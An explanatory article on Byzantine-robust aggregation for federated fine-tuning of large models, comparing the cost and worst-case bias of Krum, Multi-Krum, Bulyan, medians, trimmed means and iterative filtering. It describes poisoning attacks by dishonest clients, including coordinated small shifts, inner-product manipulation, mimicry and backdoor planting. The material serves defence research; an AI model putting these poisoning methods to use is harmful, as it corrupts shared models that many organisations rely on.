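# The cost of Byzantine-robust federated aggregation for models with hundreds of millions to billions of parameters

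## Federated fine-tuning and the problem of dishonest clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties that prefer not to share it. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a new version of the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind phones and tablets, which hold photographs and typed messages that are useful for training but often too private to collect. Hospitals or banks can train a shared model in the same way.

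Federated fine-tuning applies federated learning to a pretrained model. Developers first train a large model, such as a language model, on broad, general data, then fine-tune it by training it further for a narrower task. A single organisation may have too few examples for fine-tuning. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) gives this scarcity as a reason for organisations to pool what their models learn while each keeps control of its own data.

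The server never sees the training data, so it cannot directly check that a client did honest work, and a client that sends harmful numbers can ruin the shared model. Byzantine-robust aggregation methods combine the clients' contributions in ways that limit this damage. Most of them take more computation than a simple average, and the difference matters when each contribution contains millions or billions of numbers.

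### One round of training

In each round, the server picks a group of clients and sends them the current parameters, the numbers that determine what the model computes. Each client runs a few steps of gradient descent on its own data. At each step, it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and shifts the parameters slightly the other way. After the last step, it subtracts the parameters it received from its new ones and sends the difference, called its update, to the server. In some systems, the client sends the gradient without taking any steps, and this is also called an update.

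Let n be the number of clients in the round and d the count of numbers in each update. The server applies an aggregation rule, a procedure A that turns the n updates into one. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, write the end of the round as

new model = old model + A(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ),

where u₁ to uₙ are the updates. The next round starts from the new model. Everything that follows concerns the choice of A.

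The standard aggregation rule is FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed. It averages the clients' updates, weighting each by the client's number of training examples.

### How one client can move the average anywhere

Suppose four clients have equal amounts of data and each update is a single number, so n = 4 and d = 1. Three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, whose average is 1.0. The fourth client wants the server's average to be −5. It multiplies this target by four, subtracts the sum of the other updates, and sends the result, −23. The average is then (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 − 23) / 4 = −5.

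Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single dishonest client can make the weighted average equal any update it chooses, for updates of any length and any fixed set of non-zero weights. FedAvg's weighting therefore doesn't prevent the attack, and neither does a large number of honest clients, since the attacker can send a larger update to outweigh them. The attacker must know what the others sent to hit its target exactly, but it can spoil the model without that knowledge by sending any sufficiently large update.

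The median of the four numbers above, by contrast, is 0.95, halfway between 0.9 and 1.0, and it is the same whether the fourth client sends −23 or −23 million.

### Byzantine clients and bias

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything. The term comes from distributed computing and covers accidents as well as malice. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) lists faulty communication, numerical errors and crashed devices alongside deliberate attacks. Of the n clients, f are Byzantine. Theorists usually assume the worst about them. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule and every honest update and can work together, but that the server is reliable. Real attackers will often know less, but a guarantee that holds under these assumptions does not depend on their ignorance.

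Usually, f must stay below n/2. Suppose two clients send +1, two send −1, and the server's operator knows that two of the four are Byzantine. The operator cannot tell from the updates which pair is honest. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, proved that once f reaches n/2, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed distance of the honest clients' optimum. The limit assumes that the server has only the updates to use. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, note an exception for a server that holds its own clean data or has prior statistical knowledge. Individual rules can have stricter limits. For example, the proof for Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, requires 2f + 2 < n.

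In practice the operator doesn't know f, the number of Byzantine clients, but many rules need a value for it. Chen and colleagues showed that a rule can fail without limit if the operator's guess, f̂, is below the true f. A guess above f is safe but loosens the guarantee, since the best achievable bound on the squared error grows in proportion to f̂/(n − f − f̂). For 50 clients of which 5 are Byzantine, that ratio is 0.125 when the operator guesses correctly and 0.8 when the operator allows for 20.

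The error here is the bias, the distance between the aggregate and the average of the honest updates. In the four-client example, the plain average has a bias of 6 and the median a bias of 0.05. For updates with more than one coordinate, the distance is Euclidean. Chen and colleagues instead use the squared distance, and *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) measures from the mean of all n inputs before the attacker replaced some of them. Theorems normally bound the worst case, the largest bias that any choice of Byzantine updates could produce. Experiments show only how a rule performs against the attacks tried.

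### The attacks that experimenters use

Four simple attacks turn up in most tests of a new rule. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *TinyGuard*, use all of them:

- Random noise: the client sends random numbers in place of an update.
- Sign flipping: the client computes an honest update and sends its negative, perhaps multiplied by some factor.
- Scaling: the client multiplies an honest update by a large factor (five, in the *TinyGuard* experiments) so that it dominates the average.
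- Label flipping: the client follows the protocol faithfully but trains on examples with wrong labels.

Noise and scaling attacks often produce updates that are fairly easy to filter out because their size or direction is conspicuous. Two other attacks are harder to filter out because they were designed to defeat robust aggregation rules.

Baruch and colleagues showed that small coordinated shifts can defeat robust aggregation. Their Byzantine clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each of the d numbers, and all send the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. With 24 corrupt clients out of 50, the multiple is 1.75, so a few honest values will probably lie further from the mean, and the corrupt value can be selected as the median. The attackers need only their own clients' data to make the estimates. With a fifth of the clients corrupt, the attack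 cut the accuracy of a classifier for CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, by 50%. Baruch and colleagues also used the method to plant backdoors, hidden triggers that make the model give an answer of the attacker's choosing, without a loss of ordinary accuracy that might have revealed the attack.

Inner-product manipulation is an attack on the direction of the aggregate. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) have the Byzantine clients send a negative multiple of the honest gradient, large against the median and small against Krum, so that the aggregate points broadly opposite to the honest gradient and their inner product is negative. In their example, three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 have an average of 0.1, and two Byzantine clients send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which is only 0.2 from the honest average but has the wrong sign, so a server that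 follows it makes the model worse. The attack becomes easier as training goes on, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the random differences between clients remain. A small bias therefore does not prove the aggregate safe unless it is small relative to the honest average.

### Why honest clients can look suspicious

Most robust rules give less weight to updates that differ from the rest. This is sensible if honest updates resemble each other, as they do when all clients draw their data from the same source, but federated clients seldom do. McMahan and colleagues considered it a defining feature of federated learning that one user's data do not represent the whole population's. Such data are called heterogeneous, or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Experimenters simulate them by dividing a data set among the clients with a Dirichlet distribution, whose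 concentration parameter controls how uneven the shares are. At 0.1, some clients may hold examples of only one or two classes.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which robust aggregation rules produce a large bias without any attacker. In a version with nine honest clients, five send +1 and four send −1. The average is about 0.11, but the median is +1, and any rule that selects a single client's update must return +1 or −1.

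The same thing happens in training. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 honest clients and a data set in which some digits were much rarer than others. When the clients' data were alike, every rule they tried reached at least 97.7% accuracy. When the data differed, plain averaging reached 98.75%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each of the d numbers separately, fell to 80.4%. The models trained with the failing rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

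Differences between clients' data also make attackers harder to detect. In the mimic attack, from the same work, every Byzantine client copies one honest client's update, giving that client's data too much weight. No filter can identify the copies by their content, because they match an honest update. With 5 such clients among 25 and heterogeneous data, Krum's accuracy dropped to 37%, while plain averaging, which has no protection, kept 93%. Anyone choosing a rule for clients with very different data should therefore first check how it performs when every client is honest.

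### What an update contains: full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, the clients train every parameter of the model, so d equals the parameter count. For a model with a billion parameters, each client sends a billion numbers per round.

Many projects train only a small fraction of a model's parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, on the hypothesis that the change a model needs in fine-tuning has a simple structure. A large model consists mostly of weight matrices, and one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes that matrix and trains two thin ones beside it, for example B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as the frozen matrix, and the model adds the two together. B starts out filled with zeros, so the product doesn't change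 the model at first. A and B together are called a LoRA adapter and hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than the frozen matrix.

The loss in quality from training far fewer parameters can be negligible. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large by training 0.8 million parameters instead of 355 million. It averaged 89.0 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 88.9 for full fine-tuning.

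In a federated version such as *FedShield-LLM* (2025), the server sends clients only the adapter parameters, which they train on private data and return. The frozen parameters are not sent again after the start. For aggregation, d is therefore the number of parameters each client sends, which can be hundreds of times smaller than the number in the full model. This count can include more than the adapters. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026), the trainable parameters also include an input encoder and a module that connects it to the language model. Shorter updates do not prevent attacks, because a Byzantine client can send arbitrary adapters as easily as arbitrary gradients.

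### How costs grow with n and d

Computer scientists describe how much computation or memory a procedure needs by its order of growth. O(nd), read "order n times d", means that the amount grows in proportion to n and to d, ignoring constant factors and smaller terms. Averaging n updates of d numbers each takes O(nd) operations, because the server has to read every number once. A rule that compares every pair of updates makes roughly n²/2 comparisons over d numbers each, which takes O(n²d) operations. A rule that builds a table with one entry for every pair of the d positions in an update needs at least d² entries.

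| Order of growth | If n doubles | If d doubles | n = 50, d = 1 million | n = 50, d = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nd | ×2 | ×2 | 50 million | 50 billion |
| n²d | ×4 | ×2 | 2.5 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| d² | no change | ×4 | 1 trillion | 1 quintillion (10¹⁸) |

These figures count elementary steps or table entries. They don't include the server's speed, its memory capacity, or the time updates take to arrive.

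Mahdavi and colleagues write that for models with hundreds of millions to billions of parameters, defences whose complexity is quadratic "in model dimensionality or client count" are impractical. Zuo and colleagues likewise warn that robust aggregation takes up a growing share of each round as models grow. But quadratic growth in client count is much less of a problem than quadratic growth in dimensionality, because squaring 50 clients gives only 2,500, while squaring a billion parameters gives a number that no server can work through in a round. An adapter may also reduce the number of parameters to aggregate from billions to the low millions. Which rules can a server run at this size, and what protection do they give?

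## Working out the cost of Krum and other pairwise rules

Krum's computation grows steeply with the number of clients but only in proportion to the length of an update, so a large model does not by itself make Krum impractical. It is nonetheless the standard example of a robust rule said to need too much computation for large models. Blanchard and colleagues proposed it in the same 2017 paper that proved averaging is vulnerable to Byzantine clients, and designers of defences that need less computation still compare their work with it.

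### Krum step by step

Krum returns the one update that lies closest to its neighbours. The operator supplies a value for f, and the server then works as follows:

1. For every pair of updates, it subtracts one from the other, squares each of the d differences and adds up the squares. This gives the squared distance between the two.
2. For each update, it sorts the distances to all the others and adds up the n − f − 2 smallest. The sum is the update's score.
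3. It takes the update with the lowest score as the aggregate. If two scores tie, the client with the lower number wins.

Suppose five clients each send an update of two numbers, and f = 1. The first four are honest and the fifth is Byzantine. Each score covers the 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest neighbours.

| Update | Squared distances to the other four, in order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ = (2, 1) | 1, 2, 10, 181 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
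| u₂ = (2, 2) | 1, 1, 5, 200 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| u₃ = (3, 2) | 2, 1, 8, 221 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| u₄ = (1, 4) | 10, 5, 8, 225 | 5 + 8 = 13 |
| u₅ = (−8, −8) | 181, 200, 221, 225 | 181 + 200 = 381 |

Krum returns u₂, which is (2, 2). The average of the honest updates is (2, 2.25), so Krum's bias is 0.25. The plain average of all five updates is (0, 0.2), with a bias of about 2.9. Krum also leaves out u₄, whose sender is honest but has unusual data.

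Krum needs its limit on neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues considered a simpler rule that picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, and found that two Byzantine clients can defeat it together. If five honest clients send 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two Byzantine clients send 200 and 1,190, the average of all seven numbers is 200. The average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the simpler rule picks 200. Krum counts only three neighbours here and picks one of the honest values near 2.

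### Counting the operations

Blanchard and colleagues count the work for one update at a time. Computing its n squared distances, each over d numbers, takes O(nd) operations, and sorting them takes O(n log n). Repeating this for all n updates gives

O(n²(d + log n)).

Finding the lowest score takes only n more steps. The logarithm hardly matters, since it is below 7 for 100 clients while d is in the millions, so most authors shorten the count to O(n²d). *ByzShield* (2020) gives the same formula for Krum and two rules derived from it, Multi-Krum and Bulyan.

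This formula is quadratic in n and linear in d. In *Garfield*, Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) measured both effects on GPUs. With updates of 10 million numbers, the running time of Multi-Krum and Bulyan grew with the square of n. With 17 clients, the running time of every rule they tested grew linearly with d.

In their paper on TinyGuard, a defence that screens updates by summary statistics, Mahdavi and colleagues write that Krum's O(n²d) cost "grows quadratically with both client count and parameter count". They are wrong about parameter count, because the formula is linear in d. One of their test models has 22 million parameters, of which they train 220,000 as LoRA adapters. Moving from the adapters to the full model would make Krum's work 100 times larger, while a cost quadratic in d would grow 10,000 times.

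The mistake affects their conclusion. They expect classical defences to become infeasible at a billion parameters and their own to remain practical because its cost is linear in d, but Krum's cost is also linear in d. Krum needs roughly n times as many operations as an O(nd) rule, whatever the size of the model. Rules that use a covariance matrix do have costs that grow with the square of d, and *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) sets out to speed up these rules.

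### What Krum and Multi-Krum guarantee

Krum's original guarantee assumes that honest updates are independent, noisy estimates of one true gradient, with a standard deviation of σ in each of d coordinates. Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's expected output then points roughly in the direction of that gradient, as long as the gradient is longer than η√d·σ, where η depends on n and f. For 100 clients of which 10 are Byzantine, η is about 21, so the honest noise, √d·σ, must stay below about a twentieth of the gradient's length. This condition fails near the end of training, when the gradient shrinks, so the theorem guarantees only that training reaches a region where the gradient is small.

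Later work measures the bias directly. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule robust with coefficient κ if

(bias)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the honest updates from their own average)

for every possible set of updates and every choice of which f are Byzantine. A smaller κ is better, and no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). With 100 clients and 10 Byzantine ones, that floor is 0.125. A κ that does not depend on d still allows the bias to grow with the model, because the squared distances on the right add up over all d coordinates. If honest clients differ equally in every coordinate, the permitted bias grows with the square root of d.

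Krum stays well above the floor because it returns a single client's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. In the five-client example with m = 4, it averages exactly the four honest updates and has no bias. Multi-Krum takes practically the same amount of computation as Krum, because the server already has the scores and only has to add up m updates.

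Multi-Krum, which takes the m updates with the lowest Krum scores, went years without a proof of robustness. Blanchard and colleagues had analysed a slower version that runs Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, until it has m updates. They left open whether taking the m lowest scores from a single run was also robust. Practitioners did this anyway because it worked better than Krum. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that this method is robust and tightened the bounds for Krum.

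For n = 100 and f = 10, their formulas give a κ between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = n − f = 90. In terms of distance, Krum's worst bias is between 1.1 and 2.6 times the typical spread of the honest updates, and Multi-Krum's is between 0.7 and 1.6 times. The ranges overlap, so these figures do not prove that Multi-Krum is better in the worst case, but its upper bound is never higher than Krum's. When f is small compared with n, Multi-Krum's bound is better than Krum's only if it averages at least about 17% of the updates.

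Chen and colleagues derive an upper bound of 6(n − f)/(n − f − f̂) on Krum's κ when the operator has to use a guess, f̂, for f. With 10 Byzantine clients among 100, the bound is 6.75 if the guess is correct and 9 if the guess is 30.

### Bulyan and nearest-neighbour mixing

Distance-based rules let an attacker shift a single coordinate further as d grows. Suppose honest updates vary by σ in each coordinate, independently. The squared distance between two of them is then about 2dσ². If a Byzantine client sends the honest average in every coordinate but one, those coordinates contribute only about dσ² to its squared distance from each honest update. It can therefore shift the remaining coordinate by up to √d·σ and still be about as close to the honest updates as they are to each other. For 7 billion coordinates, that is about 84,000 standard deviations in a single parameter. *The Hidden Vulnerability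 of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) identified this problem and introduced Bulyan as a remedy.

Bulyan first applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time, until it has n − 2f updates. Then, in each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. An update with one wildly wrong number may pass the selection, but the second step excludes that number from the average. The remaining error in each coordinate is of the order of the spread among honest updates there. But Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so it tolerates at most 24 Byzantine clients among 100, compared with 48 for Krum.

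For long updates, running Krum up to n times takes O(n²d) operations in total if the server computes all distances once and reuses them. It can reuse them because removing an update does not change the distances between the others. Each further pass then only adds up numbers from a table with n² entries, whereas recomputing the distances every time could take n³d operations. Garfield, Guerraoui and colleagues' software library for Byzantine-robust training, stores intermediate results this way.

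Nearest-neighbour mixing, which Allouah and colleagues designed to run before another aggregation rule, addresses heterogeneous data instead. The server replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, counting the update itself, and passes the n mixed updates to that rule. In the five-client example, all four honest updates become (2, 2.25), and Krum then returns the exact average of the honest updates. The step takes O(n²d) operations, about as many as Krum.

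The experiments strongly support mixing. Allouah and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on very heterogeneous data with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine. They ran five attacks, including the small coordinated shifts, inner-product manipulation and mimicry described earlier, and recorded the highest accuracy reached during training under each. Averaging reached 98% without an attack. The table shows the lowest of these accuracies for each rule across the five attacks.

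| Rule | Alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 75.3% |

Random guessing among ten digits gives 10% accuracy. Mixing did not always help. Under the coordinated shifts, it lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%.

Mixing has a proven benefit only when Byzantine clients are rare, although almost a quarter of the clients in the experiment were Byzantine. It changes a rule's coefficient from κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f). For Krum with 10 Byzantine clients among 100, the bound with mixing is about 6.7, no better than the 6.6 without it. With a single Byzantine client, mixing lowers the bound from 5.9 to 0.6.

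### Rules that compare no pairs

Three common rules avoid pairwise distances: the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. The coordinate-wise median takes the median value in each of the d positions. The trimmed mean drops the b largest and b smallest values in each position, with b at least f, and averages the rest. Later authors usually credit these two rules, in this setting, to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, whereas the average minimizes the total squared distance. In the five-client example, both medians give (2, 2), as Krum does, and the trimmed mean with b = 1 gives (1.67, 1.67).

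Sorting n values in each of d positions takes O(nd log n) operations. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) note in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* that computing the median takes only O(nd) on average with a selection algorithm, which finds the middle value without a full sort. In the worst case, such an algorithm can take O(n²d). This may be why Mahdavi and colleagues list the median and the trimmed mean at O(n²d) in one passage, although they give O(nd log n) for the trimmed mean in another.

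Selection algorithms run poorly on GPUs because they branch often, and GPUs run threads in groups of about 32 that must all execute the same instruction. Guerraoui and colleagues therefore built their median from a small routine that sorts three values without branching. The median ran almost as fast as plain averaging.

The geometric median has no formula, so the server has to approximate it iteratively. The usual method, Weiszfeld's algorithm, starts from a guess and repeatedly takes a weighted average of the updates, giving less weight to those further from the current estimate. Each pass takes O(nd) operations. Zuo and colleagues point out that the passes must run one after another, which limits the speedup from an accelerator.

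In the next table, the κ entries marked "order" omit constant factors, so they show how a guarantee changes with f and n but can't be compared exactly. They come from Allouah and colleagues, who also list most of the costs.

| Rule | Operations | Clients needed | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | n²d | n > 2f + 2 | κ from 1.2 to 6.6 at n = 100, f = 10 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | n²d | n > 2f | κ from 0.5 to 2.6 at n = 100, f = 10 |
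| Bulyan | n²d | n ≥ 4f + 3 | error in each coordinate of the order of the honest spread there |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then another rule | n²d, plus the other rule | n > 2f | κ at most 8f(κ of the other rule + 1)/(n − f) |
| Coordinate-wise median | nd on average, nd log n by sorting | n > 2f | κ of order (1 + f/(n − 2f))² |
| Trimmed mean | nd to nd log n | n > 2f | κ of order f/(n − 2f) × (1 + f/(n − 2f)) |
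| Geometric median | nd per pass | n > 2f | κ of order (1 + f/(n − 2f))² |

More computation does not give a better guarantee here. The trimmed mean is among the rules that need the least computation, yet its κ shrinks towards zero as Byzantine clients become rarer, which is the best possible behaviour, while Krum's κ never falls much below 1.

*Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) tested the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum with 20 clients. When 6 clients sent the negative sum of all the honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰, the trimmed mean led to a bad model, while Multi-Krum came close to training without an attack. The result reversed when one of the 20 values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates was corrupted, as might happen with a faulty connection. If the damage is spread over all the clients, a rule that selects whole updates has no clean update to choose. The trimmed mean still worked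 because most values in each coordinate were correct.

### An example with 7 billion numbers

As an example of the size of n²d for a large model, suppose 100 clients each send 7 billion numbers, as in full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model. The figures in this example are calculated from the operation counts above, not taken from a published benchmark.

The 100 updates form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. For each pair, the server performs 7 billion each of subtractions, multiplications and additions, or 2.1 × 10¹⁰ operations. All pairs take about 1.0 × 10¹⁴ operations. Sorting the distances adds fewer than 100,000 steps. Plain averaging takes 100 × 7 billion = 7 × 10¹¹ operations, so Krum needs about 150 times as many.

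With 10,000 clients there are almost 50 million pairs, and the total rises to about 10¹⁸ operations. Averaging would take 7 × 10¹³, so the ratio grows to 15,000. If 100 clients instead send adapters of 7 million numbers, Krum needs only 10¹¹ operations, fewer than it takes to average the full updates.

By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is 4.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. Krum's work for 100 clients therefore equals training on about 2,500 tokens (a few pages of text), or 25 tokens per client. With 10,000 clients, it equals training on 2,500 tokens per client. That is still modest, but the server has to do all of Krum's work itself, while the clients train in parallel.

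### All the distances from one matrix product

Running time depends on memory traffic as well as operation counts. An accelerator, such as a graphics processor, can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from memory. A program that loops over the pairs fetches two whole updates for each pair and does very little arithmetic on each number before discarding it. With 100 clients, it fetches every update 99 times.

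A standard identity avoids this. For two updates u and v,

‖u − v‖² = u·u + v·v − 2(u·v),

where u·v is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. In the five-client example, u₁·u₁ = 5, u₃·u₃ = 13 and u₁·u₃ = 8, so the squared distance between u₁ and u₃ is 5 + 13 − 16 = 2, as before.

The server can compute all the inner products at once by stacking the updates as the rows of an n-by-d matrix U and multiplying U by its transpose. The result, G = UUᵀ, is an n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢ·uⱼ. For 100 clients, G has 10,000 entries. The squared distance between updates i and j is then Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ, which takes three operations regardless of the size of the model.

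This is faster because it uses each number many times after fetching it. Accelerators and their software are built for matrix products, whereas a hand-written loop leaves most of the hardware idle. The order of growth stays the same, since the product still takes about 2n²d operations, or half as many if the software uses the symmetry of the table.

To roughly estimate the difference, assume that each update contains 7 billion numbers of two bytes each, and that the accelerator can perform 10¹⁴ operations per second and read 2 terabytes per second. The time required is the reading time or the calculation time, whichever is longer.

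| Clients | Plain average | Krum, loop over pairs | Krum, one matrix product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 seconds | 70 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 10,000 | 70 seconds | 8 days | 4 hours |

With 100 clients, Krum needs 150 times as many operations as averaging but takes only about twice as long, because both have to read 1.4 terabytes of updates. Zuo and colleagues describe this reading, of order nd, as a lower bound for any rule that uses the full updates. The estimates leave out the time to load the updates into the accelerator's memory, which could not hold them all at once. The server can process a few million coordinates at a time and add up the resulting tables of inner products, since an inner product is a sum over coordinates.

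Other rules can use the same table. Multi-Krum and Bulyan need only the distances to make their selections. Nearest-neighbour mixing needs a second matrix product to form the mixed updates, but if Krum comes next, the server can calculate the distances between mixed updates from G and then form only the one Krum selects. Weiszfeld's algorithm can also run on G, because each of its estimates is a weighted average of the updates. Each pass then takes about n² operations instead of nd, and the server calculates the geometric median vector only once, at the end.

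The identity can be inaccurate when two updates have large norms but are nearly equal, because it subtracts large numbers to find a small one and rounding errors can be larger than the result. The server should therefore apply it to changes in the parameters, never to whole models, and add up the products at higher precision than the updates have. Subtracting the average from every update first would normally help too, but here one Byzantine client can make the average enormous. The server should also reject updates that contain infinities or invalid values before computing scores.

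### When the number of clients matters

Here n counts only the clients in a given round, which may be far fewer than those enrolled. A group of 30 hospitals has at most 435 pairs to compare. A service with a million phones that picks 100 for each round has 4,950, as in the example above. At this scale, quadratic growth in the number of pairs is a poor reason to reject Krum or rules derived from it, even for models with billions of parameters, provided the server computes the distances with a matrix product.

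Measurements on real systems support this, though the models were smaller. Guerraoui and colleagues trained image classifiers with up to 128 million parameters and at most 18 clients, in some cases with several copies of the server. Communication caused more than 75% of the slowdown from Byzantine robustness, and the aggregation rules caused only 11%.

Krum's running time grows with the square of n, so Krum becomes slow with thousands of clients per round. On the assumed accelerator, it takes four hours for 10,000 full updates, and a faster loop or a smarter sort cannot change that. If clients send adapters of 7 million numbers each instead, the same calculation takes about 14 seconds.

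An operator who needs both full updates and thousands of clients can average the updates in random groups before running Krum, as in Karimireddy and colleagues' bucketing method. Groups of 10 turn 10,000 updates into 1,000 and cut the pairwise work by a factor of 100. However, one Byzantine client can corrupt its whole group's average, so the server can tolerate fewer than 500 Byzantine clients instead of almost 5,000. The trimmed mean avoids this loss of tolerance and, even with a full sort in every coordinate, needs about 10¹⁵ operations for 10,000 clients, a thousand times fewer than Krum needs without grouping.

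## Rules whose cost grows with the square of the model's size

For one family of robust rules, the stated amount of computation grows as d² or faster. The server has to find the direction in which the updates vary most, and the textbook method uses a table with an entry for every pair of coordinates. These rules are attractive because their limit on the attacker's influence does not loosen as the number of coordinates grows, unlike the limits for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

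### How small shifts add up

Suppose 100 clients send updates, and twenty of them are Byzantine. The honest values in each coordinate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently of the other coordinates. The Byzantine clients use a small coordinated shift like that of Baruch and colleagues, sending a value one σ above the honest average in every coordinate. This raises the coordinate-wise median by 0.32σ, because 50 of the 80 honest values (62.5%) must now lie below it.

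The bias of the whole update is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, or 0.32σ × √d. That is about 320σ for a million coordinates and about 10,000σ for a billion. The error of other rules also grows with √d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower bound, growing with √(fd/n), on the worst-case error of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median.

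A coordinate-wise rule ignores which values came from the same client. An honest client is above average in some coordinates and below it in others, so its deviations largely cancel when added together. Along the diagonal, the direction that weights all coordinates equally, honest clients would typically lie within a few σ of the average. With a million coordinates, the Byzantine clients would lie about 1,000σ from the honest average. The server doesn't know in advance which direction the attackers chose, but a large coordinated shift makes the updates vary unusually widely in that direction.

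Choudhary and colleagues call rules whose worst-case bias grows with √d weak aggregators. The worst-case bias of a strong aggregator does not depend on d, as long as the honest updates' variance in their most variable direction stays the same. If V is that variance, a strong aggregator satisfies

(bias)² ≤ κ × V,

where κ depends only on n and f. The guarantees for Krum and the trimmed mean use the honest updates' total variance, summed over all d coordinates, in place of V. As Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) note in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, it can be up to d times as large as V.

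### Iterative filtering step by step

The best-known strong aggregator is iterative filtering, which *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced for estimating averages from partly corrupted data. In the experiments of *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), the errors of all earlier methods grew with the dimension, while the filter's error stayed almost equal to the sampling noise. Every update starts with a weight of 1, and the server repeats these steps:

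1. It computes the weighted average of the updates and subtracts it from each of them.
2. It builds the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table. The entry in row j and column k is the weighted average, over all clients, of the deviation in coordinate j times the deviation in coordinate k.
3. It finds the direction of greatest variance. This is the matrix's leading eigenvector, and the matching eigenvalue is the variance along it.
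4. If that variance is below a threshold, it stops and returns the weighted average.
5. Otherwise, it measures how far each update lies from the average along that direction and squares the result to get a score. It multiplies each weight by 1 − score/(highest score), so the furthest update drops out, and starts again.

The threshold is usually between 4.5 and 9 times V, which the operator has to estimate from clean updates.

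In the five-client example used for Krum, the average of all five updates is (0, 0.2). Their covariance matrix has 16.4 and 17.76 on the diagonal and 16 off the diagonal. The variance is greatest along the direction (0.69, 0.72), where it is 33.1.

| Update | Deviation along the direction | Score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ = (2, 1) | 1.96 | 3.8 | 0.97 |
| u₂ = (2, 2) | 2.68 | 7.2 | 0.95 |
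| u₃ = (3, 2) | 3.38 | 11.4 | 0.91 |
| u₄ = (1, 4) | 3.44 | 11.8 | 0.91 |
| u₅ = (−8, −8) | −11.45 | 131.2 | 0 |

The new weighted average is (2.00, 2.23), with a bias of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for Krum. The greatest variance has fallen to 1.4. Since V is 1.45, the threshold is at least 6.5, so the server stops after one removal. Unlike Krum, this method keeps almost all the information in u₄, the honest update with unusual data.

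The method works because attackers cannot move the average far without raising the variance. Suppose Byzantine updates hold a fraction ε of the total weight and lie at a distance z from the honest ones along some direction. They shift the average by εz and add about εz² to the variance. If the variance must stay below a threshold T, then z is at most about √(T/ε) and the shift is at most about √(εT). The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. With 10% Byzantine clients and a threshold of 9V, where V is the variance of the honest updates in their most variable direction, the shift is at most about 0.95√V, which is less than one honest standard deviation in that direction.

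Attackers may have spread out over several directions, so the server has to find a new one in every pass. Filtering can take up to 2f passes. Allouah and colleagues designed a version, CAF, that needs only an upper bound on f and no estimate of V. The server keeps lowering weights until their total drops below n − 2f, then returns the average from the pass in which the greatest variance along any direction was smallest. With 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, CAF's κ is 0.84.

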